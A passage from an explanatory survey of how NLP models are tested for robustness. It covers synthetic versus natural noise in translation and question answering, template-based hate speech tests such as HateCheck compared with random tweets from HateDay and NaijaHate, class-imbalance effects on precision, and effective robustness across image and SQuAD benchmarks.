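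They measured the English translations with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one. The table gives the scores for German:

| Errors in the training data | Clean test text | Text with real misspellings |
|---|---|---|
| none | 34.8 | 14.0 |
| two letters swapped | 32.7 | 13.4 |
| all letters scrambled | 33.7 | 14.5 |
| neighbouring keys | 32.9 | 13.9 |
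| real misspellings | 25.8 | 34.6 |
| scrambled letters, neighbouring keys and real misspellings | 31.3 | 31.6 |

Training on artificial errors hardly helped with real ones. Belinkov and Bisk looked at about 40 real German errors and found that 34% came from how words sound (such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem") and 32% were missing letters. None of the artificial errors imitated either type.

Memorization is a simpler explanation for the high score after training on real misspellings than a general ability to cope with errors. The misspellings in the training and test sentences came from the same list, which covered only 1,344 German words, with about 2.5 misspellings for each. Of the roughly 4 million words in the training data, 37% had an entry in the list, so the model saw each misspelling about 440 times on average and could learn it like any other word. A fairer test would use different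 misspellings in training and testing.

Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, obtained a better result with artificial errors alone. They added two more types, deleted and inserted letters, and left 60% of the training words unchanged. Their model had never seen the real misspellings before the test. For German, its BLEU scores were:

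| Words misspelled in the test | Clean training data | With artificial errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.2 | 33.5 |
| 2.4% | 32.7 | 33.0 |
| 9.7% | 27.9 | 31.3 |
| 39.4% | 12.5 | 23.3 |

At the highest error rate, the training recovered half of the lost points for German, 28% for French and 21% for Czech. Deleted letters contributed most. Without them, the score for German dropped from 23.3 to 15.0. This fits Belinkov and Bisk's finding that a third of the German errors they examined were missing letters. So training on artificial errors helped when those errors resembled real ones.

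But the benefit depends on the error rate. The misspellings are real, but few people misspell 39% of their words. With 2.4% of words misspelled, the gain was only 0.2 points, and on clean German text the training lowered performance by 0.7 points.

Karpukhin and colleagues also tested the method on Reddit posts with no added errors. The score rose from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English and fell from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French, so there was no clear benefit. Reddit posts contain few misspellings, but many new words, emoticons and abbreviations such as "catho" for "catholique". TED talks with real misspellings inserted, which both studies used, still differ from the text that people post online. *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise* (2019) reports that imitating features typical of social media made a translation system more resilient to naturally noisy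 text.

### Training on artificial changes to handle edits

Wu and colleagues asked the same question about reading comprehension. They collected edited versions of SQuAD's training passages, added them to the original training data and retrained six encoder models. They also tried 13 kinds of artificial change, one at a time. Five kinds alter characters, for example by imitating scanning errors, and eight alter words, for example by deleting them or replacing them with synonyms.

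Training on artificial changes helped the models with natural edits, sometimes more than training on natural edits did. This differs from Belinkov and Bisk's result, but they tested translation systems, which have to deal with every misspelled word. A reading comprehension model only has to find the answer, and many Wikipedia edits make a passage clearer.

The way the researchers measured the improvement also makes it hard to interpret. They tested the retrained models on the challenge sets, with these F1 scores for SQuAD 1.1 before and after training on natural edits:

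| Model | Original passages | Edited passages | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 70.5 → 63.4 | 47.6 → 51.9 | 32% → 18% |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.2 → 87.2 | 79.5 → 76.5 | 12% → 12% |
| DeBERTa-large | 92.5 → 91.8 | 78.5 → 81.5 | 15% → 11% |

DistilBERT's relative loss nearly halved, but mostly because its score on the original passages fell. A similar change could occur without any gain in robustness. Questions were selected for the challenge sets based on the encoder models' answers, which were right or wrong partly by chance. A new training run would not repeat all of those chance results, so scores would tend to fall on the original passages and rise on the edited ones. Retraining the models on the unaltered data with a different random seed would show how much of the change is due to this effect.

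Chance could also explain why some artificial changes did better than natural edits. If all 14 kinds of training were equally good, training on natural edits would come first by chance only one time in 14. The artificial changes may well help, but testing the retrained models on a fresh random sample of edited passages would give much stronger evidence.

### Fluent changes and corrupted text

The edits that mislead models are often good English. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) directly compared fluent changes with corrupted text. GPT-4o altered existing test items in 17 ways, from misspelling a word to rewriting a sentence in Singaporean English, with about 100 altered items for each type of change in each task. For the four classification tasks, crowd workers rejected items that were not fluent or did not contain the intended change. Crowd workers also judged whether the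 correct label had changed. For mathematics and instruction following, the researchers checked the answers.

This step prevents the problem with DROP. In one mathematics problem, a class has 12 boys and 12 girls, and a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are on the varsity team. The question is how many students are not on the team. GPT-4o changed "are on varsity" to "are not on varsity", which changed the correct answer from 17 to 7, and the researchers updated the answer to match.

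The score for each change is the share of items on which the model went from right to wrong or from wrong to right:

U = (100/N) Σ |mᵢ − oᵢ|,

where oᵢ is 1 if the model got the original item right and 0 otherwise, and mᵢ is the same for the altered item. (For names, where answers can be partly right, both are F1 scores.) The table gives averages over eight models for the first four tasks and over five large language models for the last two:

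| Change | Pronouns | Contradictions in dialogue | Sentiment | Names | Mathematics | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| spelling | 5.5 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| capitalisation | 7.6 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 11.5 | 2.2 | 9.1 |
| punctuation | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 7.8 | 1.4 | 8.7 |
| active to passive | 26.2 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 7.7 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| casual style | 15.8 | 7.2 | 5.5 | 8.8 | 4.0 | 11.0 |
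| negation | 24.4 | 30.0 | 19.1 | 7.4 | 12.8 | 23.2 |

On most tasks, models were less stable under the fluent changes than under the corruptions. The main exception was finding names, where capital letters are a useful clue. Negation affected models most overall, but it often changes the correct answer, so it tests whether a model notices a new meaning. Changes to passive voice or casual style are meant to preserve the meaning, so they are better for comparison with misspellings.

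Even this comparison is not quite fair, because rewriting a sentence changes more of it than misspelling one word does. The difference is also much smaller for some newer models. On pronouns, BERT scored 35.8 for passives and 11.2 for spelling, while GPT-5 scored 9.5 and 7.1, a difference of about two items.

A high U does not necessarily mean that accuracy fell, because U also counts improvements. When GPT-4o replaced names with ones from under-represented regions, models often found the new names more easily, and U was still 25.8. Random variation also raises U. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 ran at a setting where answers vary from one run to the next. If a model guesses between right and wrong on 10% of the items, two runs on identical text will differ in correctness on about 5% of all items. Repeated runs on the original items would show how much of U comes from this variation. Without them,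 the finding that these reasoning models are less stable than others on some tasks remains uncertain.

GPT-4o wrote the altered sentences on request, so they are not natural data, although Otmakhova and colleagues call the fluent changes "natural". Some of the sentences are unusual, such as "They were not unafraid of the robots". The test also has about the same number of items for each kind of change, regardless of how common that change is in real text.

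In some more recent results, fluent changes do not do more damage. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that changes to the surface form of a prompt hurt language models most, while paraphrases were comparatively harmless and sometimes improved the scores of open models. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested 18 open models and found that simulated keyboard errors also lowered the scores of both small and large models.

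The choice of measure can also change the ranking. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered 30% of the characters, words or tokens (the units of text a model reads) in Wikipedia passages and gave the passages to GPT-2. Random characters changed GPT-2's continuations more than random tokens did, but random tokens made the passages themselves much harder for GPT-2 to predict. Synonyms had less effect than either on both measures.

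## Hate speech detectors on a test suite and on a day of Twitter

The Wikipedia study used real passages, but people wrote many of its questions for a dataset. Hate speech research allows a more direct comparison, because researchers have run the same detectors on short test sentences and on tweets drawn at random from a single day. Mean average precision was 87.2% on the sentences and 9.4% on the tweets. However, average precision falls when hate speech is rare, and this alone could produce a gap of that size.

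### From interviews to test cases

To learn what moderation systems get wrong, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) began *HateCheck* by interviewing 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate, and by reviewing earlier research. Several interviewees worried that people who quote a hateful post to condemn it have their own post flagged.

This work produced a list of 59 abilities that a detector might need, and the researchers kept 29. They left out abilities that depend on anything beyond a single English text, such as the rest of a conversation, and cases where people disagree about what is hateful, such as jokes. They define hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one. Groups are protected based on characteristics such as race, religion, gender and disability.

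Eighteen of HateCheck's 29 tests contain hateful sentences. The other 11 contain harmless or rude sentences that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants", the counterpart of "I hate immigrants". These contrasts make HateCheck a pattern-based test, since a detector that treats words for groups of people as a sign of hate will wrongly flag "No Muslim deserves to die".

Most of the cases come from 460 templates with a slot for a group or a slur. Each template with a slot for a group appears once for each of seven groups, including women, Muslims and disabled people, so a difference in accuracy between groups cannot come from the rest of the sentence. Five people labelled each case. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers removed the case and all others from the same template. This left 3,728 cases, of which 68.8% are hateful.

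Annotators hardly ever called a case unrealistic, but the sentences are only about nine words long and their meaning is plain. *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the suite to ten more languages. Native speakers adapted the English cases, and 69.7% of the new cases are hateful.

### What HateCheck showed

The original study tested two BERT models, each trained on a different collection of tweets, and two commercial detectors. One of these was Perspective, a free service from Google. The table gives accuracy on some of the tests:

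| Test | BERT, first dataset | BERT, second dataset | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| hate with swear words | 82.9% | 72.9% | 100% |
| harmless swearing | 99.0% | 100% | 98.0% |
| abuse of individuals, unrelated to a group | 27.7% | 55.4% | 84.6% |
| positive statements about a group | 21.7% | 52.9% | 54.0% |
| quoting hate to condemn it | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% |
| negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% |

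Overall, Perspective was right on 76.6% of the cases and the BERT models on 63.2% and 60.2%. A program that labeled every case hateful would score 68.8%, so the overall accuracy is less informative than the separate tests. HateCheck was meant to reveal differences like the one between the two BERT models, which had almost identical scores on held-out data from their own collections but were right on 71% and 37% of the template cases about disabled people.

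Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a HateCheck test shows only that a detector lacks one particular weakness. They present the suite as a complement to evaluation on real hate speech, so using its average score to predict performance on Twitter goes beyond what they claimed.

### A random sample of tweets

Hate speech is so rare on large platforms that a random sample contains very little of it. Researchers who build datasets therefore usually search for tweets with suspicious keywords, which changes both the amount and the kind of hate speech they find. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu et al., 2024) instead uses a random sample of 240,000 tweets posted on 21 September 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three people labelled each tweet. On average, 0.7% were hateful, or about 1,700 tweets.

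The HateCheck test suite exists for six of the eight languages, so the researchers could also test detectors on it. Mean average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

To calculate average precision, researchers rank all posts by the detector's score and move a threshold down the list. At each point, *recall* is the share of all hateful posts that are above the threshold, and *precision* is the share of posts above the threshold that are hateful. Average precision is the mean precision across all levels of recall.

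A detector that assigned random scores would get about 69% on HateCheck and 0.7% on HateDay, because those are the shares of hateful items. The real detectors' 87.2% on HateCheck is 18 points above chance, and their 9.4% on HateDay is about 13 times chance. The academic figure is harder to compare with chance, because only 5% of posts are hateful in some widely used datasets and more than 40% in others, and an average over such datasets mixes very different baselines.

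### How much rarity alone lowers the score

Suppose a detector flags 80% of hateful posts and 10% of all others, wherever they come from. The table applies it to 10,000 posts with HateCheck's share of hate and to 10,000 with HateDay's:

| | 68.8% hateful | 0.7% hateful |
|---|---|---|
| hateful posts | 6,880 | 70 |
| hateful posts flagged | 5,504 | 56 |
| other posts flagged | 312 | 993 |
| precision | 95% | 5% |

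The detector makes the same judgements in both columns. Its precision falls because there are now far more harmless posts for it to flag by mistake. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, gives the general formula:

precision = TPR / (TPR + FPR/r),

where TPR is the share of hateful posts that the detector flags (the recall), FPR is the share of other posts that it flags, and r is the number of hateful posts divided by the number of others.

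Average precision covers every threshold, so calculating it requires an assumption about how FPR rises with TPR. Take an invented detector for which FPR = TPR³. To catch half of the hateful posts, it has to flag 12.5% of the others. At recall *t*, its precision is 1/(1 + t²/r), and averaging this over all values of *t* from 0 to 1 gives

average precision = √r × arctan(1/√r).

When 68.8% of posts are hateful, r is 2.2 and the result is 88.0%, close to the reported mean for HateCheck. When 0.7% of posts are hateful, r is 0.007 and the result is 12.5%.

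The exact figure depends on the assumed curve. If the scores of hateful and other posts instead form two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give 87.2% on HateCheck, average precision is about 3% when 0.7% of posts are hateful. The reported 9.4% lies between the two results, so the fall from 87.2% is not evidence that the detectors are worse at separating hateful from other posts on Twitter than on HateCheck.

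Detectors may even be better at telling hateful posts from harmless ones on Twitter than on HateCheck. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) took a larger sample from the same day of Twitter and scored it with the best conventional detector for each language. The 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores included about half of the hateful ones. The invented detector has to flag 12.5% of the harmless posts to find half of the hateful ones. A likely reason for the difference is that most tweets look nothing like hate, while HateCheck's harmless cases are written to resemble it.

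Even this good ranking gives low precision. In the 2026 study, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, so a million tweets would contain 2,900 hateful ones. The top 3.2% would be 32,000 tweets, of which 1,450 would be hateful, a precision of 4.5%. If the share of hateful texts were the same as in HateCheck, the same detector at the same threshold would have a precision of 97%.

*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) recommends using a test set only to estimate the true-positive and false-positive rates, then calculating precision for the share of positives expected in use. This calculation adjusts for the number of harmless posts, but HateCheck would still not predict precision on Twitter because its harmless sentences are not representative of harmless tweets. At its standard threshold, Perspective flagged 51.8% of HateCheck's non-hateful cases. If it did the same on Twitter,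 it would flag more than half of all tweets.

### What rarity does not explain

Detectors also differ from one another on real tweets, and between languages, for reasons other than the amount of hate. In the 2026 study, Perspective had the highest average precision of the conventional detectors in all eight languages. The table compares its scores with the amount of hate in each sample of 30,000 random tweets:

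| Language | Hateful tweets | Share | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 0.60% | 31% |
| Turkish | 151 | 0.50% | 2% |
| Spanish | 97 | 0.32% | 28% |
| Arabic | 76 | 0.25% | 8% |
| German | 74 | 0.25% | 12% |
| English | 58 | 0.19% | 11% |
| Indonesian | 37 | 0.12% | 8% |
| Portuguese | 32 | 0.11% | 21% |

Turkish has the lowest score and Portuguese the third highest. If rarity were the only influence, Portuguese would have the lowest score and Turkish would score almost as well as French. The Portuguese figure is uncertain because it is based on only 32 hateful tweets, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference between French and Turkish.

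A study of Nigerian Twitter shows how much the training data matter. Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024), in *NaijaHate*, tested detectors on 30,000 random tweets, of which 0.16% were hateful, and on about 2,000 tweets that the detectors had scored highly, of which 50% were hateful. These are some of the average precisions:

| Detector | Training data | Highly scored tweets | Random tweets |
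|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3 | varied Nigerian tweets | 85.3% | 29.7% |
| Conversational BERT | varied Nigerian tweets | 86.2% | 22.6% |
| Perspective | not public | 60.2% | 4.3% |
| XLM-T | tweets about Fulani herdsmen | 68.9% | 3.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | no special training | 60.3% | 3.1% |
| XLM-T | American posts | 51.8% | 0.6% |

Every detector scored much lower on random tweets, as expected, because hate speech is rarer in them. But that rarity can't explain the differences between detectors, which were all tested on the same random tweets and scored from 0.6% to 29.7%. The model trained on American posts had scored 84.2% on held-out data from its own dataset, slightly more than DeBERTaV3's 82.3% on held-out Nigerian tweets. Despite these similar scores, DeBERTaV3 scored about 50 times as high as the American-trained model on random Nigerian tweets.

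### Which detector comes first

Someone choosing a detector may care more about whether it beats the alternatives than about its exact score. The table in the HateDay paper gives average precision for four systems in six languages, so their rankings can also be compared. Tonneau and colleagues use the table to show how far performance falls, but they do not report the comparison of rankings that follows.

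The system that scores highest on HateCheck also scores highest on HateDay in all six languages, while the leader on the academic datasets does so in only four. HateCheck therefore predicted the best detector on real tweets better than the academic datasets did, even though scores on its template sentences were further from the scores on those tweets. Below first place, the order of systems on HateCheck differs from the order on HateDay in English and Spanish.

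The two rankings have the same leader in all six languages, but the languages are not independent trials, because Perspective leads on HateDay in most of them. If they were independent, six matches would be very unlikely to occur by chance, since unrelated rankings would share a leader one time in four in each language. As it is, the result may show little more than that Perspective, a commercial service, was better than the three alternatives.

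The choice of systems also favours agreement between HateCheck and HateDay. One of the four entries is an open-source model, apparently the one that scored highest on HateDay in that language. An open-source model that did very well on HateCheck but badly on real tweets would therefore be left out of the table.

For *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020), trained annotators wrote about 40,000 texts over four rounds, trying to fool a detector that the researchers retrained between rounds. Models trained on the later rounds were harder to fool and scored higher on HateCheck. In the HateDay paper's full list of models, a detector from this project has the highest English HateCheck score, 98.7%, but its average precision on HateDay is 4.2%. With every model included, the same model leads on both tests in five of the six languages.

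Someone who picked an English detector by its HateCheck score would have chosen this one and missed better ones. Its training may partly explain this. Annotators wrote the training texts to expose a detector's mistakes, and 54% of the texts were hateful. Training on such texts should help a detector with HateCheck's contrasts, but much less with the variety of harmless tweets it must not flag.

The Nigerian results also agree only in part across the two test sets, although both sets consist of real tweets. The two detectors trained on varied Nigerian tweets take the top two places on both sets, but in the opposite order. Perspective has the third-highest score in the table on random tweets and the second-lowest on the highly scored ones. Its lead over the next two detectors on random tweets is well within the error, since that sample contains only about 48 hateful tweets. A large difference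 between detectors can show up in either kind of test, but a small difference in one may not appear in the other.

### Errors that templates could have covered

The HateDay researchers name two main causes of the low scores. Detectors often mistake offensive posts for hateful ones, and academic datasets focus on different target groups from those attacked most often on Twitter. In the 2026 study, among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest detector scores, 38% were offensive without attacking a protected group. Most of the other wrongly flagged tweets quoted or mentioned hate without expressing it, or depended on context or spelling.

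HateCheck covers several of these problems:

| Source of errors on Twitter | Closest tests in HateCheck | Perspective's accuracy there |
|---|---|---|
| offensive posts | swearing; abuse of objects, individuals and unprotected groups | 63–98% |
| quoted or mentioned hate | two tests of posts that condemn hate | 16–18% |
| unusual spelling | five tests, all with hateful sentences | 68–89% |
| context outside the post | none | – |
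| other target groups | seven groups, in equal numbers | about 80% for each |

The tests of quoted hate came closest to predicting errors on real text. The interviewees had named this weakness, HateCheck confirmed it in Perspective, and the same kind of error then turned up among random tweets. Perspective did worst on HateCheck's tests of negated hate, but the 2026 study does not list negated hate among the main sources of error, possibly because people seldom write sentences like "No Muslim deserves to die".

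A test suite can cover a type of error and still give little warning of how much trouble it will cause on real text. Perspective correctly left 84.6% of HateCheck's insults against individuals unflagged, an error rate of 15.4%. On Nigerian Twitter, offensive tweets were ten times as common as hateful ones. In 10,000 tweets with 16 hateful and 160 offensive ones, a detector that wrongly flags 15.4% of the offensive tweets will flag about 25 of them. Even if it finds every hateful tweet, more than half of the tweets it flags will be merely offensive. A template suite can measure the error rate, but predicting the share of wrong flags also requires the ratio of offensive to hateful tweets, which has to come from outside data.

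The same is true of target groups. Adding a group to the templates is easy, and the multilingual version covers lower-caste people in Hindi, for example, but someone first has to find out whom people attack in each language. Because each group has the same number of test cases, the average score gives no extra weight to the groups that receive the most abuse. Filling the same template with different group names will also miss insults that people use only against one group.

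Part of the disagreement arises because HateDay and HateCheck define hate differently. HateDay counts attacks on political groups as hateful, while HateCheck labels "Death to all capitalists" as non-hateful because capitalists are not a protected group. A detector that follows HateCheck's rule could therefore score lower on HateDay. The 2026 study counted only attacks on protected groups, and its best average precision still ranged from 2% to 31%, so the definition cannot be the main reason for the low scores.

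Human disagreement also limits what any detector can achieve. Chance-corrected agreement between annotators was 0.93 on HateCheck, but only 0.50 when the 2026 annotators sorted tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral. HateCheck's makers deliberately chose sentences with clear labels, which excluded many of the borderline posts that moderators have to judge.

### A newer model and human reviewers

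The 2026 study also tested GPT-5.1, a much newer and more general model than the other detectors, using a prompt that defined hate speech. It found most of the hateful tweets but also flagged a great many that weren't hateful, so its precision was very low. It answered only yes or no, without a score, so it has no average precision to compare with Perspective's.

The prompt may have made GPT-5.1 look worse than it is. The instructions were to count "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group as hate, whereas the annotators looked for direct attacks and incitement to violence. GPT-5.1 may have flagged some tweets because it followed these instructions. Testing it with the annotators' guidelines in the prompt would show how much this mismatch lowered its precision.

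Whether a precision of a few per cent is a failure depends on what happens to the flagged tweets. A platform that deleted the top-ranked 3.2% of tweets would remove about 21 harmless or merely offensive tweets for every hateful one. If people read those tweets instead, the ranking would save them a lot of work, because they would find half of the hateful tweets by reading 32,000 out of a million. That would take one person 320 hours at the study's assumed speed of 100 tweets an hour. On Nigerian Twitter, reading the top 1% would uncover up to 60% of hateful tweets, according to Tonneau and colleagues.

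Tonneau and colleagues simulated such a system with three moderators reading each tweet, ranking tweets by both their hate score and how widely they were spreading. With the number of moderators Twitter had reported, the system would have prevented an average of 24.5% of the engagement with hateful tweets across six languages. Preventing 80% in all eight languages would have cost 7.9% of Twitter's annual revenue. These results depend on staffing and on which tweets spread, which HateCheck and average precision don't measure.

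Perspective API, the detector that performed best in most of these comparisons, will close on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Researchers will then be unable to repeat the comparisons with it.

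## Robustness scores and accuracy on new real-world data

The comparison of HateCheck with HateDay covered only four detectors per language. Studies of image classification and question answering have compared far more models, some on altered data and some on newly collected data. A model that is good at its task tends to score higher on every test, so two tests can rank models alike simply because both reflect general ability. Researchers can account for this when they have so many models to compare.

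### Separating robustness from accuracy

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. Some tests used existing photos altered with noise, blur, simulated fog or tiny changes calculated to fool the classifier. Others used unaltered photos that researchers had gathered separately. They asked whether models that cope well with artificial changes also do better on new photos than their ordinary accuracy would predict.

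They call this surplus *effective robustness*:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model *f* on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the new data, and β(x) is what a typical model with standard accuracy *x* scores on the new data. To estimate β, the researchers fitted a line to the scores of 78 models built without special robustness techniques.

In the paper's example, one model's accuracy falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the new data, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. If typical models with 80% on the standard test score 69% on the new data, and those with 90% score 83%, the effective robustness of the two models is 75 − 69 = 6 points and 76 − 83 = −7 points. The first model is more robust, but the second is one point more accurate on the new data, so someone who only needs to classify such photos should choose the second.

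A technique can raise a model's effective robustness while making the model less accurate. Taori and colleagues tested classifiers on neighbouring video frames that look almost the same to people. Models trained to resist tiny calculated changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of videos. But on the same videos, ResNet-50 networks trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate than a ResNet-50 with ordinary training.

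### Little transfer between artificial and natural changes

For models with ordinary training, standard accuracy almost perfectly predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2, a set of new photos collected in the same way as ImageNet's test set. The difference between a model's actual accuracy on the new photos and this prediction is its effective robustness. Robustness to artificial changes predicted very little of it. The correlation was 0.24 for changes such as noise and blur, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation between models, and −0.05 for changes calculated to fool a model.

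Most techniques that made models robust to artificial changes did not consistently help on new photos. Larger and more varied training data helped in some cases, but the best result on ImageNetV2, from a model trained on 300 million images, only reduced the accuracy loss from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Another model trained on the same images had slightly negative effective robustness.

The correlations were also low because even the models that stood out on ImageNetV2 had an effective robustness of only one or two points, which left little variation for any artificial test to predict. Taori and colleagues also averaged over many artificial changes. Robustness to some individual changes, such as blur and brightness, correlated better with the natural results, although training on those changes did not make models substantially more robust to new photos.

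Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, argue that a better choice of artificial changes gives better predictions. For each pair among 40 kinds of change, they checked whether training a network on one made it more robust to the other. They then sorted the changes into six categories and built test sets with the same number from each, so that no single kind of robustness would dominate the score.

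Scores on collections with three changes from every category had an average correlation of 0.748 with results on five sets of natural images, compared with 0.702 and 0.650 for two existing benchmarks. Variety mattered more than quantity, as six changes from only two categories gave 0.668, while one from each of the six categories gave 0.716. But the comparison used only 21 models, and Laugros and colleagues used the same five image sets to identify the properties of a good collection and then to report the improvement.

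The result also doesn't contradict Taori and colleagues, because Laugros and colleagues used a different measure, the plain drop in accuracy (acc₁ − acc₂). If better models lose less accuracy on both artificial and natural changes, the two drops will correlate even if training for one kind of change doesn't help with the other. This may be why the existing benchmarks reached correlations of 0.857 and 0.920 on ImageNetV2, where Taori and colleagues found 0.24. Laugros and colleagues say their models had comparable ordinary accuracy, but the models range from a small ResNet-18 to a far larger network with extra training data.

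Both studies concern images, and their results may not hold for text. Slightly blurring a photo of a cat doesn't change its correct label, but replacing one word in a sentence can. Tests like HANS also target a known spurious pattern, which artificial changes to images rarely do.

### New passages for SQuAD

The closest equivalent for text is *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) built four new test sets for SQuAD by repeating its original procedure with new passages. One set came from Wikipedia, like SQuAD itself, and the others from *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. Each set contains about 8,000 to 10,000 questions. As in the Wikipedia study, only the passages are natural data.

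The researchers tested more than 100 models that others had submitted to SQuAD's public leaderboard. They answered about 1,000 questions per set themselves. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in models' new scores that a straight line based on their SQuAD scores explains.

| New passages | Average F1 loss, models | Average F1 loss, people | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.99 |
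| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 0.90 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 | 0.89 |

People's scores fell about as much on Amazon reviews as on new Wikipedia passages, so the reviews are not much harder in themselves. Models' scores fell far more on the reviews. Faulty questions cannot explain this, because removing malformed and unanswerable questions from a large part of the Amazon set changed the average score by less than 0.1 points.

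Although scores fell, SQuAD scores were still a good predictor of which models would do best on the Amazon reviews. Each additional point on SQuAD came with about 1.4 more points on Amazon. BERT-Large scored 92.7 on SQuAD and 80.8 on Amazon, while the much older BiDAF scored 77.2 and 56.2. The ranking was less reliable among models with similar SQuAD scores. Two versions of XLNet scored 95.1 and 94.9 on SQuAD, but the first scored 81.7 on Amazon and the second 85.7.

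Miller and colleagues also tried to explain the losses by measurable differences in the data. Reddit passages lead to a somewhat different mix of answers, for example in the share that are names or numbers, but this would have lowered scores by only 2–3 points, and the actual drop was 14. Differences in sentence structure and in the kind of reasoning required explained even less. Tests for only these suspected causes would therefore have missed most of the problem.

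### What an adversarial test could add

The same models were also tested on AddSent, an adversarial test for SQuAD. A program adds a sentence to the passage that resembles the relevant text but does not change the right answer, much like the Wikipedia edit that introduced another Goldman Sachs executive. After crowd workers remove faulty sentences, the test tries up to five and records the model's lowest score.

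SQuAD scores predicted AddSent scores (R² = 0.73) less well than they predicted scores on any of the new passages. AddSent therefore measures something besides ordinary accuracy, but Miller and colleagues do not report whether that additional information helps predict scores on the new passages.

A plain correlation would not answer this. The square roots of 0.73 and 0.89 are 0.85 and 0.94, which are the correlations of SQuAD scores with AddSent and Amazon scores. If AddSent contained no additional information about Amazon, the two would still have a correlation of 0.85 × 0.94, or about 0.81, because both depend on general ability. To remove this effect, researchers can calculate the partial correlation:

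r(A, N | S) = (r_AN − r_AS × r_NS) / √((1 − r_AS²)(1 − r_NS²)),

where A is the adversarial score, N the score on new data and S the standard score. If AddSent and Amazon scores had a correlation of 0.81, the partial correlation would be about 0. If it were 0.90, the partial correlation would be about 0.55, and AddSent would be a useful addition.

Even then, the benefit would be small across the whole set of models, since SQuAD scores already explain 89% of the variation in Amazon scores. It could still matter to someone choosing between two models with almost the same SQuAD score, such as the two versions of XLNet.

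### More than 350 question-answering models

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) extended this work to more than 350 models with between 11 million and 175 billion parameters. It used SQuAD as the standard test and 15 other datasets as new sources, including the four by Miller and colleagues. The others include text from medical articles and school textbooks, and questions people typed into Google.

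Among models trained on SQuAD in the usual way, accuracy on SQuAD again largely determined accuracy on other data. Architecture and size made little difference between models with the same SQuAD score. RXF and FreeLB, two training methods designed to make models more robust, also had no noticeable benefit. Both use forms of adversarial training, so this agrees with what Taori and colleagues found for images. But Awadalla and colleagues did not run a pattern-based test on these models, so their result does not show whether such a test predicts accuracy on new data.

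The main exceptions were language models that were not trained on SQuAD and answered from a prompt with a few worked examples or none. For a given SQuAD score, they did better on the other datasets than trained models did. On SQuAD, the best model that used worked examples scored more than 10 points below the best trained model, but the two scored about the same on the other datasets. Training GPT models on more SQuAD examples, from 16 up to 1,024, lowered their effective robustness.

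Calling such models "more robust" can be misleading, because a model can rise above the trend either by doing better on new sources or by doing worse on SQuAD, for example if it hasn't learned how SQuAD's annotators phrase their answers. In either case, a SQuAD score is a poor basis for choosing between a trained model and a prompted one.

Two benchmarks can rank models similarly even when their test data look very different. In *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained and tested 20 kinds of model separately on each of 32 benchmarks. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two benchmarks order every pair of models the same way and 0 if they agree on half the pairs. NaturalQuestions, whose questions come from Google's search logs, and SQuAD had a τ of 0.84, so they agreed on about 92% of pairs.

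Several benchmarks made by automatically deleting words from real text agreed nearly as well with NaturalQuestions, with values of 0.75 to 0.88. But models ranked quite differently on bAbI, a set of simple stories generated from a simulated world, than on human-written benchmarks. According to Liu and colleagues, an artificial benchmark gives similar rankings only if it requires skills that also help on human-written questions, such as recognising paraphrases.

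Each benchmark came with its own training data, so these results compare ways of building a model. They do not show that a model trained on SQuAD will do well on real search questions. Among the models Gupta and colleagues tested that scored at least 85 F1 on their own dataset, the best result on NaturalQuestions was 66.5, or 26.4 points below that model's score on its own dataset.

### Which drop to measure

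All these comparisons take the score on the original data as the starting point. To allow for new data that are simply harder, Calderon and colleagues also use the score of a model trained on those data. Let SS be the score of a model trained and tested on the source data, ST its score on the target data, and TT the score of a model trained and tested on the target data. Then

source drop = SS − ST
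target drop = TT − ST
source drop = target drop + (SS − TT).

If SS is 90, ST is 75 and TT is 80, the model loses 15 points, ten because the new data is harder and five because it trained on a different source. Nobody trained a model on the Amazon reviews for comparison, but people's accuracy fell only slightly on them, which suggests that difficulty explains only a little of the 17-point drop.

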